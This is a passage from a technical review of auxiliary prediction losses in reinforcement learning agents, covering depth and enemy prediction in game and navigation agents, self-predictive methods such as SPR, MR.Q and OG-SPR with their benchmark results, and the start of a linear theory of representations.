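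Adding reward prediction to the plain agent improved its results in four mazes and worsened them in the I-maze. The comparison is fair because both agents clipped their rewards. Adding reward prediction to D2 made little difference. D2 alone averages 0.995 of the best area in each maze, and the combination averages 0.981.

Mirowski and colleagues also doubled the training time in Random Goal 2 to test whether the auxiliary loss merely speeds up learning. A simpler agent with one LSTM and no auxiliary task improved from 57 points to 90, but the D2 agent had scored 103 with half the experience. They concluded that the auxiliary task does more than speed up learning. I don't think the comparison supports this very well, because the simpler agent also lacked the second LSTM and the velocity input.

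A high score does not show that an agent has learned to remember the way to the goal. In Random Goal 1, the D2 agent took 14.0 seconds to find the goal and then 7.1 seconds on average to return to it, which suggests that it remembered the way. In Random Goal 2, the times were 15.4 and 15.0 seconds, which gives little sign of memory.

Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, studied this more systematically with a simplified agent that had both depth heads and loop closure. They generated 1,100 mazes, trained agents on up to 1,000 of them and tested the agents on the other 100. When tested in the same maze it was trained on, the agent returned to a randomly placed goal faster than it had first found it, though not by the shortest path. In unfamiliar mazes, it returned no faster. On a simple square map with two routes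 to the goal, it took the shorter one 50.4% of the time, no better than chance.

Dhiman and colleagues did not train the agent without its auxiliary losses, so their results do not show whether the losses helped. But they show that learning to predict depth and loop closures is not enough to give an agent a general ability to build and use maps. This also matters for interpretation, because an agent that detects loop closures is not necessarily keeping a map.

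### Depth as a target and depth as an input

Mirowski and colleagues tried giving depth to the agent as a fourth image channel. This agent learned more slowly than agents that saw only colour and had to predict depth, even though its input contained strictly more information. An agent that receives depth as an input still has to learn from occasional rewards how to use it, whereas an auxiliary loss trains the convolutional layers at every step, even when there is no reward for a long time.

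Predicting depth bands also worked better than predicting depth as a number with a squared error. If a pixel lies on the edge of a doorway, its depth might be equally likely to be 2 metres or 8 metres. The squared error is then lowest for a prediction of 5 metres, where there is nothing, while a classifier can put half its probability on each real possibility. Mirowski and colleagues give this limitation of the squared error as a reason for using bands. However, an earlier version of their agent used the squared error on a finer map of 8 by 16 pixels, so the difference in resolution may also have contributed to the result.

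### Stability without reward clipping

Clipping rewards is a common way to stabilise training. The value loss is a squared error, so an unexpected reward of 10 can produce a loss 100 times as large as an unexpected reward of 1, and a few such events can disrupt the network. But clipping also changes the task. Mirowski and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.3 or 0.5 and then capped them at 1, so a goal was worth two to three times as much as an apple instead of ten times. The agent then had too little reason to leave the apples and look for the goal.

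When the researchers removed reward clipping, the three agents without auxiliary losses (one with no LSTM, one with a single LSTM, and Nav A3C) became unstable in training and scored worse than before. With depth prediction, an agent could still learn fairly steadily from the full rewards, so the researchers could drop clipping, which had been holding scores down. This is probably the clearest evidence in the paper that an auxiliary loss can make learning more stable as well as faster.

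The evidence is limited to learning curves averaged over the five best runs, which would hide many of the runs that collapsed. Mirowski and colleagues claim only that depth prediction reduces the problem "to some extent". One plausible explanation is that the depth loss gives the shared layers a steady error signal that does not depend on reward, so a sudden large value error does less damage. Mirowski and colleagues did not test this.

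They also sorted all 64 runs of each agent by the area under the learning curve, much as Jaderberg and colleagues had done with final scores. Agents with auxiliary losses had high values in more of their runs. The caveat about UNREAL's sorted curves applies here too, so this is only modest evidence that auxiliary losses make agents less sensitive to hyperparameters.

### Predicting enemies in Doom

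Lample and Chaplot (2016), in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose a much narrower privileged target. Their first agent for the shooting game Doom fired constantly, even with no enemy in view. A small penalty for using ammunition did not change this, and a large one stopped the agent from shooting at all. They suspected that the agent could not recognise enemies.

Lample and Chaplot modified the game engine to report which kinds of object were visible in each frame. Their agent was a recurrent Q-network, which estimates the value of each action from the output of an LSTM. They attached a head with 512 hidden units to its convolutional layers and trained the head to predict whether an enemy was visible, adding a cross-entropy loss to the Q-learning loss. After 65 hours of training, the best ratio of kills to deaths was below 2.0 without the extra loss and above 4.0 with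 it.

Lample and Chaplot also tried having a separate network detect the enemies and feeding its predictions into the LSTM, but this did no better than the original agent. Together with the result on depth as an input, this suggests that the benefit comes from training the shared layers to predict the target, not from giving the agent the information. Both comparisons are small, though, and they do not report how much their results varied between runs.

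The enemy detector also helped the researchers choose training settings. It reached its best accuracy, about 90%, within a few hours, while training the whole agent took up to a week. Detection accuracy correlated with final performance, so the researchers could reject poor settings early. Without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, accuracy levelled off at 70%. They inferred that the agent needed dropout, and the final scores supported this.

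The detector also stayed in use after training, when it helped to choose between the agent's two networks, one for fighting and one for exploring. The exploring network takes over if the detector finds no enemy or the ammunition has run out. On three unfamiliar maps, this arrangement raised the ratio of kills to deaths from 3.12 to 6.94. Because the designers made the choice of network depend on the detector's output, that output helps a person predict which network will act next. The fighting network's choice of where to aim remains as opaque as before.

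### Navigation in realistic houses

Later researchers moved from mazes to simulated homes. *Vision-based Navigation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an A2C agent that navigates to a destination shown to it in an image. Besides UNREAL's tasks, the agent had three heads on its last convolutional layer, which predicted the depth map, a segmentation of the current image, and a segmentation of the destination image. A segmentation labels every pixel with the type of object it belongs to. Each head had a squared-error loss with a weight of 0.1. Predicting the destination's segmentation was meant to keep the network from ignoring that image early in training.

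The agent trained in 16 houses. With the additional tasks, it needed about 3 million frames to reduce the average episode to 200 steps, compared with about 8 million with UNREAL's tasks alone. The researchers did not test the three tasks separately. They also pretrained the network on about 20,000 labelled images before reinforcement learning and did not isolate the effect of doing so, so the speed-up can only be attributed to the combination of the tasks and the pretraining.

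Ye, Batra and colleagues (2020), in *Auxiliary Tasks Speed Up Learning PointGoal Navigation*, avoided privileged targets. Their agent had a colour camera and a position sensor, and had to reach given coordinates in photorealistic scans of real houses. Previous work had nearly solved this task, but only with 2.5 billion frames of experience. Ye and colleagues excluded depth prediction, which they say is known to make the task much easier, because they wanted a method that would also work outside a simulator.

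They measured success weighted by path length (SPL), in which a failed episode scores 0 and a successful one scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. An agent that always arrives but walks twice as far as necessary would score 0.5. The figures are averages over four seeds after 40 million frames, in houses the agent had not encountered in training.

| Auxiliary tasks | SPL |
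|---|---|
| None | 0.545 ± 0.010 |
| Estimate the time between two observations | 0.564 ± 0.017 |
| Infer the actions taken between observations | 0.588 ± 0.011 |
| Recognise true future observations, up to 16 steps ahead | 0.663 ± 0.010 |
| Seven tasks, losses added together | 0.696 ± 0.013 |
| Seven tasks, each with its own recurrent layer | 0.707 ± 0.006 |

In the third of these tasks, the head receives the agent's next actions and must identify which encoded observations actually followed and which are decoys. The seven tasks are the first two and five versions of the third, with predictions ranging from 1 to 16 steps ahead. The best agent reached the plain agent's final score after 7 million frames, 5.5 times as fast as the plain agent did. Early in training, however, agents with auxiliary tasks learned more slowly than the plain agent and overtook it only after 4 or 5 million frames.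 Ye and colleagues suggest that the extra losses interfere with training before the network has learned what earns reward.

Ye and colleagues also tried starting from a visual encoder that other researchers had trained to predict depth. The resulting agent reached an SPL of about 0.61, better than the plain agent and slightly worse than the agent trained with the weakest version of the future-recognition task. Because the depth training ended before reinforcement learning started, this result doesn't test depth as an auxiliary loss. They showed, however, that an agent can gain a great deal without any privileged target.

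### What privileged targets cost outside a simulator

After training, the agent no longer needs privileged targets from the simulator, because it can act without its prediction head. Continuing to train it on real images is harder, because no simulator provides targets for those images.

Kulhánek, Derner and Babuška (2020), in *Visual Navigation in Real-World Indoor Environments Using End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the agent with the segmentation heads for a real robot. Segmenting the real images would have required either manual labelling or a second neural network, whose errors and extra computation they expected to reduce the benefit. They therefore replaced both segmentation tasks with plain reconstruction of the two images. They kept depth prediction because a camera with a depth sensor could record the targets while the robot collected its training images. After training,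 the robot needed only an ordinary camera.

How hard it is to get the training data therefore depends on the target. Depth requires a better camera during data collection, while object labels require human annotators or another fallible network. For some targets, such as the exact forces on a robot's feet, there may be no practical way to get the correct values.

In an office, the robot reached its goal in 26 of 30 trials. The comparison with other agents used 1,000 simulated journeys through the recorded office images:

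| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction, depth and UNREAL tasks | 93.6% |
| No auxiliary tasks | 92.2% |
| UNREAL tasks only | 86.3% |

The gap between the first two agents could be due to chance, even before allowing for differences between training runs. UNREAL's tasks alone seem to have hurt performance, although in the earlier simulated rooms they had raised the success rate from 42% to 99.9%. Kulhánek and colleagues suggest that the robot's 90-degree turns were the cause. The views before and after a turn did not overlap, so it was very hard to predict how an action would change the image, and the loss mostly added noise.

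### Privileged information in the robots of 2025 and 2026

Recent robots still learn from privileged information, but often by a different method called teacher-student distillation. A teacher policy first learns in simulation with information that a real robot would lack. A student policy then learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour from realistic sensor data. *HERMES* (2025), a paper on manipulating objects with dexterous robot hands, treats this second step as essential for moving such a policy from simulation to reality.

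Three projects from 2026 follow the same pattern. In *Now You See That*, the teacher of a walking humanoid receives scans of ground height, while the student receives depth images degraded to imitate the faults of real cameras. In *Learning Vision-Based Omnidirectional Navigation*, the teacher uses laser distance measurements, and the student relies on depth estimated from a single camera. In *GuideWalk*, the student combines a noisy depth image with a map of the terrain beneath the robot.

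Distillation does not need privileged labels on real images, but it can make the agent harder to interpret. An auxiliary depth head produces a depth map that a person can compare with the scene, whereas a student that copies its teacher's actions need not output depth or any other scene property, even if its behaviour depends on one.

Other robots use depth as an input, the option that did worse in the 2016 mazes. The agent in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) perceives its surroundings only through depth sensors and learns without a teacher. *DeFM* (2026) gives the usual reason for using depth: it measures geometry directly and helps a policy transfer from simulation to a real robot. This doesn't contradict the 2016 result, which concerned how fast a small network learned in a game. Depth sensors have problems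 too, and *NavRL++* (2026) still describes the transfer from simulation to reality as unresolved, with mismatched sensor readings as a primary cause. An auxiliary loss for depth or segmentation does not appear to be central to any of these designs, though some may include one in a minor role.

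## Controlled experiments on predicting future states

Training an agent to predict depth requires a simulator or a special camera, but training it to predict future states requires only the observations it already receives. Future states are therefore a convenient auxiliary target, even for a robot in a real building. Several of the most sample-efficient agents published since 2020 train on this kind of prediction loss.

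### Observation prediction and self-prediction

Both methods start from an encoder $f$, which computes a representation $z_t = f(s_t)$ from the agent's state, usually a stack of the last few images. In observation prediction, a decoder $D$ takes the representation and the agent's action and produces the next observation $o_{t+1}$. With a squared error, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{obs} = \lVert D(z_t, a_t) - o_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

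A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels contains 21,168 numbers, and this loss weights them all equally, so a small but important object barely affects the total. Jaderberg and colleagues suspected that their reconstruction loss had the same weakness.

In self-prediction, the agent predicts its own future representation instead of the image. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, gave the method its best-known form, SPR. A transition model $h$ starts from the current representation and rolls it forward, using the actions that the agent actually took:

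$$\hat z_{t+1} = h(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+k+1} = h(\hat z_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

The target for each prediction comes from a second network, the target encoder $f_m$, which processes the state that the agent really reached: $\tilde z_{t+k} = f_m(s_{t+k})$. The loss adds up the mismatch $d$ over $K$ steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{self} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} d(\hat z_{t+k}, \tilde z_{t+k})$$

The target encoder is a slowly updated copy of the ordinary one. If $\theta$ stands for the encoder's weights and $\theta_m$ for the copy's, each update sets

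$$\theta_m \leftarrow \tau\theta_m + (1-\tau)\theta$$

With $\tau = 0.99$, each update moves the copy 1% of the way towards the current encoder. The agent uses $h$ only to train the layers below it, not to plan.

Self-prediction is appealing in environments like Labyrinth, where the walls shimmer, because the encoder can leave the shimmer out of both the prediction and the target. A decoder has to reproduce it to get a low error. The main problem with self-prediction is that the encoder can also leave out useful information.

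### How self-prediction can collapse

Suppose an agent opens a door and finds a red room or a blue room with equal probability. The encoder represents the red room as +1 and the blue room as −1. Before the door opens, the agent cannot tell from what it sees which room is behind it, so the best prediction is 0, and the squared error is always 1.

Training could still reduce this error by changing the encoder. If the encoder represented the rooms as +0.1 and −0.1, the error would drop to 0.01, although the agent would be no better at predicting the room. If it represented both as 0, the error would disappear. In the extreme case, which researchers call collapse, the encoder produces the same output for every state and the transition model always predicts that output. The loss is then zero, but the policy no longer receives any information that distinguishes a wall from a portal.

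Observation prediction does not have this problem because the encoder cannot change the image it has to predict. Contrastive losses, such as the one Ye and colleagues used, avoid it by making the encoder distinguish the true future from decoys, called negative samples. An encoder that gives every observation the same representation cannot do this. SPR has neither safeguard, since it works without reconstruction or negative samples, according to *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

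SPR instead puts a stop-gradient on the target, so the loss treats $\tilde z_{t+k}$ as a constant during each update. In the example, the two rooms' representations stay at +1 and −1 while the agent learns to predict 0, and the prediction error no longer pulls them together. Updating the target encoder slowly also gives the transition model a steadier target.

Collapse is still possible with these measures, because a constant encoder would have zero loss and the target encoder would eventually copy it. The stop-gradient only removes the direct push toward collapse. Other losses can help by requiring the encoder to distinguish between states. The reinforcement learning loss does this to some extent, and DeepMDP, an earlier self-predictive agent, added a loss for reconstructing the observation.

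The choice of $d$ matters too. SPR uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For a prediction of (3, 4) and a target of (6, 8), the squared error is 25, but the cosine similarity is 1, the maximum. Shrinking every representation therefore doesn't reduce the loss, though pointing them all in the same direction still does.

### SPR and the contribution of image augmentation

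Schwarzer and colleagues added self-prediction to Rainbow, a Q-learning agent that combines several earlier improvements. They trained the agent to predict five steps ahead and gave the auxiliary loss a weight of 2. They tested it on Atari 100k, where an agent has 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, to learn each of 26 games.

They also used image augmentation, shifting each image slightly and varying its colours at random. Augmentation helps even without an auxiliary loss, so the useful comparison is with an agent that has the same augmentation but no self-prediction. The table gives human-normalised scores as fractions.

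| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ, the previous best by median | 0.357 | 0.268 |
| SPR without augmentation | 0.463 | 0.307 |
| Rainbow with augmentation, no self-prediction | 0.480 | 0.346 |
| Matching two augmented versions of the present state | 0.507 | 0.271 |
| SPR, one step ahead | 0.570 | 0.301 |
| SPR, five steps ahead | 0.704 | 0.415 |

Schwarzer and colleagues' main result is a median score 55% higher than the previous best. The improvement over their own augmented Rainbow is 20% in the median and 47% in the mean, so much of the 55% gain in the median comes from augmentation and other changes to the agent.

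Schwarzer and colleagues cite a follow-up to CURL, a contrastive method that had seemed to greatly improve Atari agents. The follow-up suggested that most of CURL's benefit came from its augmented images. SPR's gains are less easily attributed to augmentation, because predicting five steps ahead raised both the mean and median scores, whereas matching two versions of the present state raised the mean only slightly and lowered the median.

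The SPR results are averages over ten seeds per game, compared with five for most competing methods. But the score table doesn't show the spread across seeds, so it is hard to tell how reliable the difference in medians is. Schwarzer and colleagues also warn that a handful of games can determine the median.

They also tested the protections against collapse. Without the stop-gradient, the median score fell to 0.278, below that of the augmented agent with no self-prediction. With squared error instead of cosine similarity, the agent had a mean score of 0.047, barely better than random play.

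The slow update mattered less. With augmentation, the best setting was $\tau = 0$, which makes the target encoder an exact copy of the current one, so only the stop-gradient separates the two. This setting works poorly in BYOL, a related method for learning from images without rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that it works in SPR because the reinforcement learning loss also discourages collapse.

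Another comparison shows a problem that also appears in later agents. SPR passes its convolutional features through a projection, a layer shared with the Q-learning head, before comparing them. When Schwarzer and colleagues removed the projection and applied the loss directly to the convolutional features, the mean score fell to 0.437 and the median to 0.171, both below those of the agent without self-prediction. They suggest two reasons. The convolutional layers hold only about 80,000 of the network's three to four million parameters, so the loss could train little of the network. The loss may also have forced these early layers to ignore differences that later layers needed.

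### MR.Q and the benefits of a model without planning

Some of the strongest agents of the early 2020s learned a model of their environment and used it to plan or to generate imagined experience. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, hypothesised that the real benefit of learning a model is the representation it produces. Their agent, MR.Q, learns to predict what will happen next but never uses the predictions to plan.

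MR.Q encodes the state as $z_s$ and then combines it with the action to form $z_{sa}$. From $z_{sa}$, a linear layer predicts three things: the next state's representation, the reward, and whether the episode will end. The agent feeds its predicted representation back in and repeats the process over a short horizon $H$. The encoder's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{enc} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \lambda_R \mathcal{L}_{reward}^{(t)} + \lambda_D \lVert \hat z_{s,t} - \tilde z_{s,t} \rVert^2 + \lambda_T \mathcal{L}_{end}^{(t)}$$

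where $\tilde z_{s,t}$ again comes from a target encoder. MR.Q copies the current weights into this encoder at fixed intervals instead of blending them in gradually. The design draws on a linear analysis in which accurate predictions of the reward and the next features limit the error of the value estimate.

Unlike UNREAL and SPR, MR.Q trains its encoder only with $\mathcal{L}_{enc}$, not with the value and policy losses. Its predictions therefore replace the reinforcement learning loss in the shared layers rather than adding to it.

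Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q in 118 environments with ten seeds and one set of hyperparameters. It had the highest average score on both versions of the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot control tasks with either images or readings of the robot's joints and body as input. It scored slightly below TD7, an earlier self-predictive agent, on the Gym locomotion tasks. On Atari it scored below DreamerV3, a model-based agent with 40 times as many parameters.

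The agent scores well without ever planning, which fits the hypothesis, but removing the encoder's loss shows the effect of that loss more directly. The table gives the change in average score over five seeds. In the Gym column, a change of 1 equals the full score of TD3, a standard agent. In the Control Suite columns it equals 1,000 points, and in the Atari column it equals the gap between random and human scores.

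| Change to MR.Q | Gym locomotion | Control Suite, body readings | Control Suite, images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the encoder on the value loss instead | −0.56 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.78 |
| Remove the target encoder | −0.53 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.86 |
| Predict only one step ahead | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.33 |

Training the encoder on the value loss instead made the agent worse on every benchmark, and all four 95% intervals exclude zero. The size of the effect varies, and on the image-based control tasks the score fell by 70 points out of a possible 1,000, with an interval from 30 to 90.

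Removing the target encoder from MR.Q hurt performance more than removing all the predictive losses on three of the four benchmarks. Self-prediction without protection against collapse can evidently be worse than no self-prediction, as it was in SPR. MR.Q nevertheless uses a squared error, which had severely reduced SPR's performance. The reward and termination losses may explain why MR.Q can use it, since they give the encoder targets that it can't alter, but neither set of experiments isolates the reason.

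The first row of the table also does not isolate the benefit of self-prediction, because that change removes the reward and termination predictions too. The reward loss clearly matters on Atari. MR.Q predicts the reward by assigning probabilities to ranges of values, and replacing this with a squared error lowered performance by 0.79, about as much as removing all three losses.

Other researchers have since used the design. For example, *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses MR.Q as the base agent for experiments on larger networks.

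### Combining both losses in OG-SPR

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, combined the two families. They argued that self-prediction encourages a representation whose future the agent can predict over many steps but does not tie it to what the agent sees, while predicting only the next observation does the reverse. Their agent, OG-SPR, minimises

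$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{value} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{obs} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{short} + 5.0\,\mathcal{L}_{self}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{short}$ is the error in predicting the total discounted reward over the next three steps. Unlike in MR.Q, the value loss trains the encoder together with the auxiliary losses.

OG-SPR also has two small linear layers that Liu and colleagues call adapters. The first maps the encoder's output to the latent state, which the policy, the value estimate and self-prediction all use. The network combines the latent state with the action into a shared state-action representation. The value outputs and the decoder use this representation directly, while self-prediction uses it only after it passes through the second adapter. The shared representation therefore has to contain the information needed to compute the next latent state, but does not have to match that state.

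Liu and colleagues trained the agent on images in 28 DeepMind Control tasks for 500,000 steps, with five seeds per task. They compared it with MR.Q, DreamerV3, the image-augmentation agent DrQ-v2, and a recent observation-predictive agent, which they left unnamed to keep their submission anonymous. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the tasks.

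| Agent | Mean score (maximum 1,000) | Mean relative to DrQ-v2 | Interquartile mean relative to DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 510 (497–523) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DreamerV3 | 536 (507–563) | 1.94 (1.64–2.24) | 1.21 (1.14–1.32) |
| MR.Q | 599 (591–606) | 2.84 (2.72–2.96) | 1.29 (1.24–1.36) |
| Unnamed observation-predictive agent | 607 (602–612) | 2.65 (2.51–2.80) | 1.25 (1.20–1.31) |
| OG-SPR | 626 (620–632) | 5.05 (4.40–5.71) | 1.61 (1.50–1.76) |

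OG-SPR scored best on every measure, but the size of its lead varies widely. Its mean score is 4.5% higher than MR.Q's, while its mean score relative to DrQ-v2 is 78% higher than MR.Q's. The second lead is so large because DrQ-v2 learned almost nothing on some tasks. On a task where a humanoid robot had to walk, DrQ-v2 scored 2 points, MR.Q 3 and OG-SPR 15. If a random agent scores 1, DrQ-v2 improved on it by only 1 point, so the relative scores are 2 for MR.Q and 14 for OG-SPR, although neither robot can really walk. This task would then account for about a fifth of the gap between their relative means. On the interquartile mean, which such tasks affect less, OG-SPR leads by 25%.

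Most of the individual results also favour OG-SPR. It outscored MR.Q on 21 of the 28 tasks, tied on one, and lost the other six by 3 to 28 points. The most convincing evidence comes from the humanoid tasks after 2 million steps, when the scores were high enough to mean something:

| Humanoid task | DreamerV3 | MR.Q | OG-SPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 2 (1–3) | 48 (3–93) | 316 (299–333) |
| Stand | 11 (7–17) | 79 (8–200) | 339 (284–401) |
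| Run | 4 (1–9) | 27 (4–50) | 100 (94–106) |

MR.Q's wide intervals suggest that it began to learn in some of its five runs but not in others. OG-SPR was more stable on that task, learning to walk about equally well in every run. On four tasks with a simulated dog, however, OG-SPR's scores often varied more between seeds than MR.Q's did.

The extra losses add computing time. On one task, OG-SPR took 14.2 hours to train, MR.Q 12.0 and the unnamed agent 7.7. A reduced version of DreamerV3 took 32.7 hours.

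### What the separate parts of OG-SPR contribute

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the agent one at a time:

| Version | Mean score | Mean relative to DrQ-v2 | Interquartile mean relative to DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete OG-SPR | 626 | 5.05 | 1.61 |
| No observation prediction | 615 | 4.29 | 1.63 |
| No self-prediction | 608 | 2.62 | 1.26 |
| No short-term reward prediction | 613 | 4.60 | 1.59 |
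| No adapters | 597 | 3.73 | 1.39 |

The version without adapters applies self-prediction directly to the shared representation. Its mean score was 597, lower than the 608 of the version without self-prediction. Self-prediction still helped on the relative measures, presumably because it made a difference on the hardest tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that a direct loss constrains the shared representation too much. SPR's poor results without its projection fit this explanation, but in both cases the evidence is scores rather than a direct measurement of the constraint.

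The table also weakens the case for combining the two families. Without observation prediction, OG-SPR scored 615, 16 points above MR.Q. Adding observation prediction raised the score by another 11 points but slightly lowered one of the relative measures. These averages have no confidence intervals, so differences this small could be due to chance. Most of the improvement over MR.Q seems to come from other parts of the design, such as the first adapter.

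The best combination also varies by task. On the simulated cheetah running task, the version without self-prediction scored 854 (823–881) and the complete agent scored 780 (772–789). Liu and colleagues used the same loss weights for every task, which they note may not be ideal. They chose the self-prediction weight by trying several values on two of the 28 test tasks, including one dog task, which may slightly inflate the results there.

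Combining the losses brought no clear benefit on Atari 100k. OG-SPR's mean score was 0.81 of human performance, below MR.Q's 0.90 and the unnamed agent's 0.93. The six-year-old SPR had the highest interquartile mean of the four, at 0.43 to OG-SPR's 0.42. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent designed for continuous movements may need more than minimal changes to work well with a game controller's separate buttons.

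### Environments where prediction adds little

When the input is images, an auxiliary loss can help just by training the network to extract visual features. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments*, Lange, Krystiniak and colleagues (2023) tested whether prediction still helps when the agent already receives direct measurements, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. They trained a separate network to predict the next observation, the change in the observation, or the next reward. Two standard algorithms, TD3 and SAC, then took that network's internal representation as input. They ran each experiment with five seeds and plotted the best and worst runs as well as the average.

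For a pendulum with three input numbers, the auxiliary tasks made little difference to the final score or sample efficiency. For a hopping leg with 11 inputs, prediction improved sample efficiency with TD3 but not with SAC. The gains were clear for a running cheetah and a humanoid. Predicting the next observation and predicting the change worked about equally well, and both outperformed reward prediction in the complex environments.

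The most striking result came from a task in which a robot arm had to slide a puck to a distant target. The reward stays constant until the arm hits the puck, and TD3 learned nothing on its own. With either form of next-state prediction, TD3 solved the task at least partly, but SAC did not improve in the same way.

Lange and colleagues then added hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed attempts as if the puck's final position had been the goal, giving the agent many more successes to learn from. With this addition, the auxiliary tasks no longer helped TD3. They made learning with SAC more reliable, raising the average mainly because two of the five runs without them had failed to learn at all. The best run without them did as well as the best run with them.

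The agents with auxiliary tasks also had an additional network, which turned, for example, 17 measurements of the cheetah into 257 features, while the standard agents received only the raw measurements. The gains could therefore come partly from the larger network. Lange and colleagues argue that size alone cannot explain the success with the puck, since a larger network would not solve the problem of the constant reward, but they did not test the same network without the predictive loss. They suggest that the representation may have included a useful quantity, such as the distance from the arm to the puck, but they did not check. They acknowledge that their method does not produce interpretable representations.

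Combining several auxiliary tasks isn't always better than using one. Lange and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on Atari by Shelhamer and others, in which a combination of tasks never clearly outperformed the best single task.

Prediction may be more useful when an agent must track other agents it can't always see. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, trained cooperating agents to predict their teammates' movements and future rewards. They report an average improvement of 16% and steadier training in a predator-prey game and simulated football. The prediction targets were privileged, because they came from a central controller that observed every agent during training.

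### Predictions that mean nothing to a person

Zheng and colleagues' random predictions of pixel changes also concern the future, and they matched or beat pixel control. In a game with four actions, the agent learns 528 of these predictions at once.

Zheng and colleagues compared these random predictions with two hand-designed auxiliary tasks. One was to predict the return with ten discount factors, and the other was CURL. On the same Atari games, the random predictions matched or substantially exceeded both. CURL, which had helped when data was scarce, reduced scores over long training. The random predictions were also fairly robust to the choice of settings. In Breakout, Zheng and colleagues varied four settings one at a time, trying 20 values of each, and every setting had a range of values that worked well.

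The choice of which behaviour to predict is also flexible. *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning* (2022) tested agents that first learned to predict future observations under various policies, then used the frozen representation to learn the main task. Predictions about an agent that moved at random usually improved learning. Predictions about the policy that solves the main task were often among the least useful, and in one case they slowed learning compared with no pretraining. The environments were small, and the comparison appears to leave out the experience gathered during pretraining, so the results are better evidence of which predictions work best than of sample efficiency.

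A toy experiment by Zheng and colleagues helps explain why meaningless predictions can work. An agent wanders at random in a 7 by 7 room with a reward in one cell of the top row, and the network has to learn the value of every cell. Only the auxiliary predictions train the representation. To learn the values correctly, the network must distinguish any two cells with different values.

Zheng and colleagues first had the agent predict whether it would bump into a wall if it moved in each of the four directions. These predictions differ for each corner, each edge and the middle, which divides the room into nine groups of cells. Predictions for sequences of two moves also separate the cells one step away from a wall, which makes 25 groups. With three moves, all 49 cells have different predictions. The value estimates became more accurate as the sequences got longer, and with three moves they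 were as accurate as those of a network trained directly on the reward.

Another target was the discounted number of the agent's future collisions with walls. Its meaning is equally plain, but training on it produced a representation about as poor as that of a random, untrained network. The room is symmetrical, so the target is the same for a cell near the reward and its mirror image on the far side. The network could therefore predict the target without distinguishing between the two cells.

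Zheng and colleagues then replaced the predictions about bumping into walls with predictions about random features of the image. Predicting one random feature did not work very well, but predicting 64 eventually worked as well as the complete predictions about bumps. The random features mean nothing to a person, but predicting them worked because together they differ from cell to cell.

An auxiliary target can therefore be useful or meaningful without being both. This matters especially for self-prediction, where the targets are activations of the agent's own network. The loss requires those activations to be predictable, but it does not require any of them to correspond to a quantity a person could name.

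## Theory of what an auxiliary loss does to a representation

In Zheng and colleagues' toy room, predictions helped to the extent that they separated cells with different values. Several theoretical papers study this effect more generally by replacing the deep network with a linear model, which is simple enough that researchers can calculate which differences between states an auxiliary loss preserves. These calculations mostly concern what a probe could read from the representation, and are much less relevant to whether a single unit corresponds to anything a person could name.

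### The linear model

Suppose an environment has $n$ states and the agent describes each state $s$ by $k$ numbers, the feature vector $\phi(s)$, where $k$ is smaller than $n$. Writing one feature vector per row gives an $n \times k$ matrix $\Phi$, which is the representation. A linear head is a list of weights $w$, and its value estimates for all the states are

$$\hat V = \Phi w$$

The transition matrix $P$ describes how the agent moves under a fixed policy. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of going from state $i$ to state $j$ in one step. If $r$ lists the reward in each state, the true values satisfy $V = r + \gamma PV$, so

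$$V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

A linear head can only produce weighted sums of the columns of $\Phi$. These sums make up the span of $\Phi$, so the agent can represent $V$ exactly only if $V$ lies in that span. The theory is therefore largely about which span an auxiliary loss produces.

The answers usually involve the eigenvectors of $P$. An eigenvector $u$ assigns a number to each state so that $Pu = \lambda u$. Averaging this pattern of numbers over the agent's possible next states gives the same pattern multiplied by $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. Patterns with an eigenvalue near 1, such as which wing of a building the agent is in, persist from step to step. A pattern with eigenvalue 0 disappears after one step.

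### Two rooms with two cells each

Cells 1 and 2 are in the first room, and cells 3 and 4 are in the second. At each step the agent goes to each cell of its present room with probability 0.45 and to each cell of the other room with probability 0.05:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & 0.45 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.45 & 0.45 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.45 & 0.45 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.45 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

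| Eigenvector | Values in cells 1 to 4 | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Which room | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.8 |
| Which cell of the first room | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Which cell of the second room | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0 |

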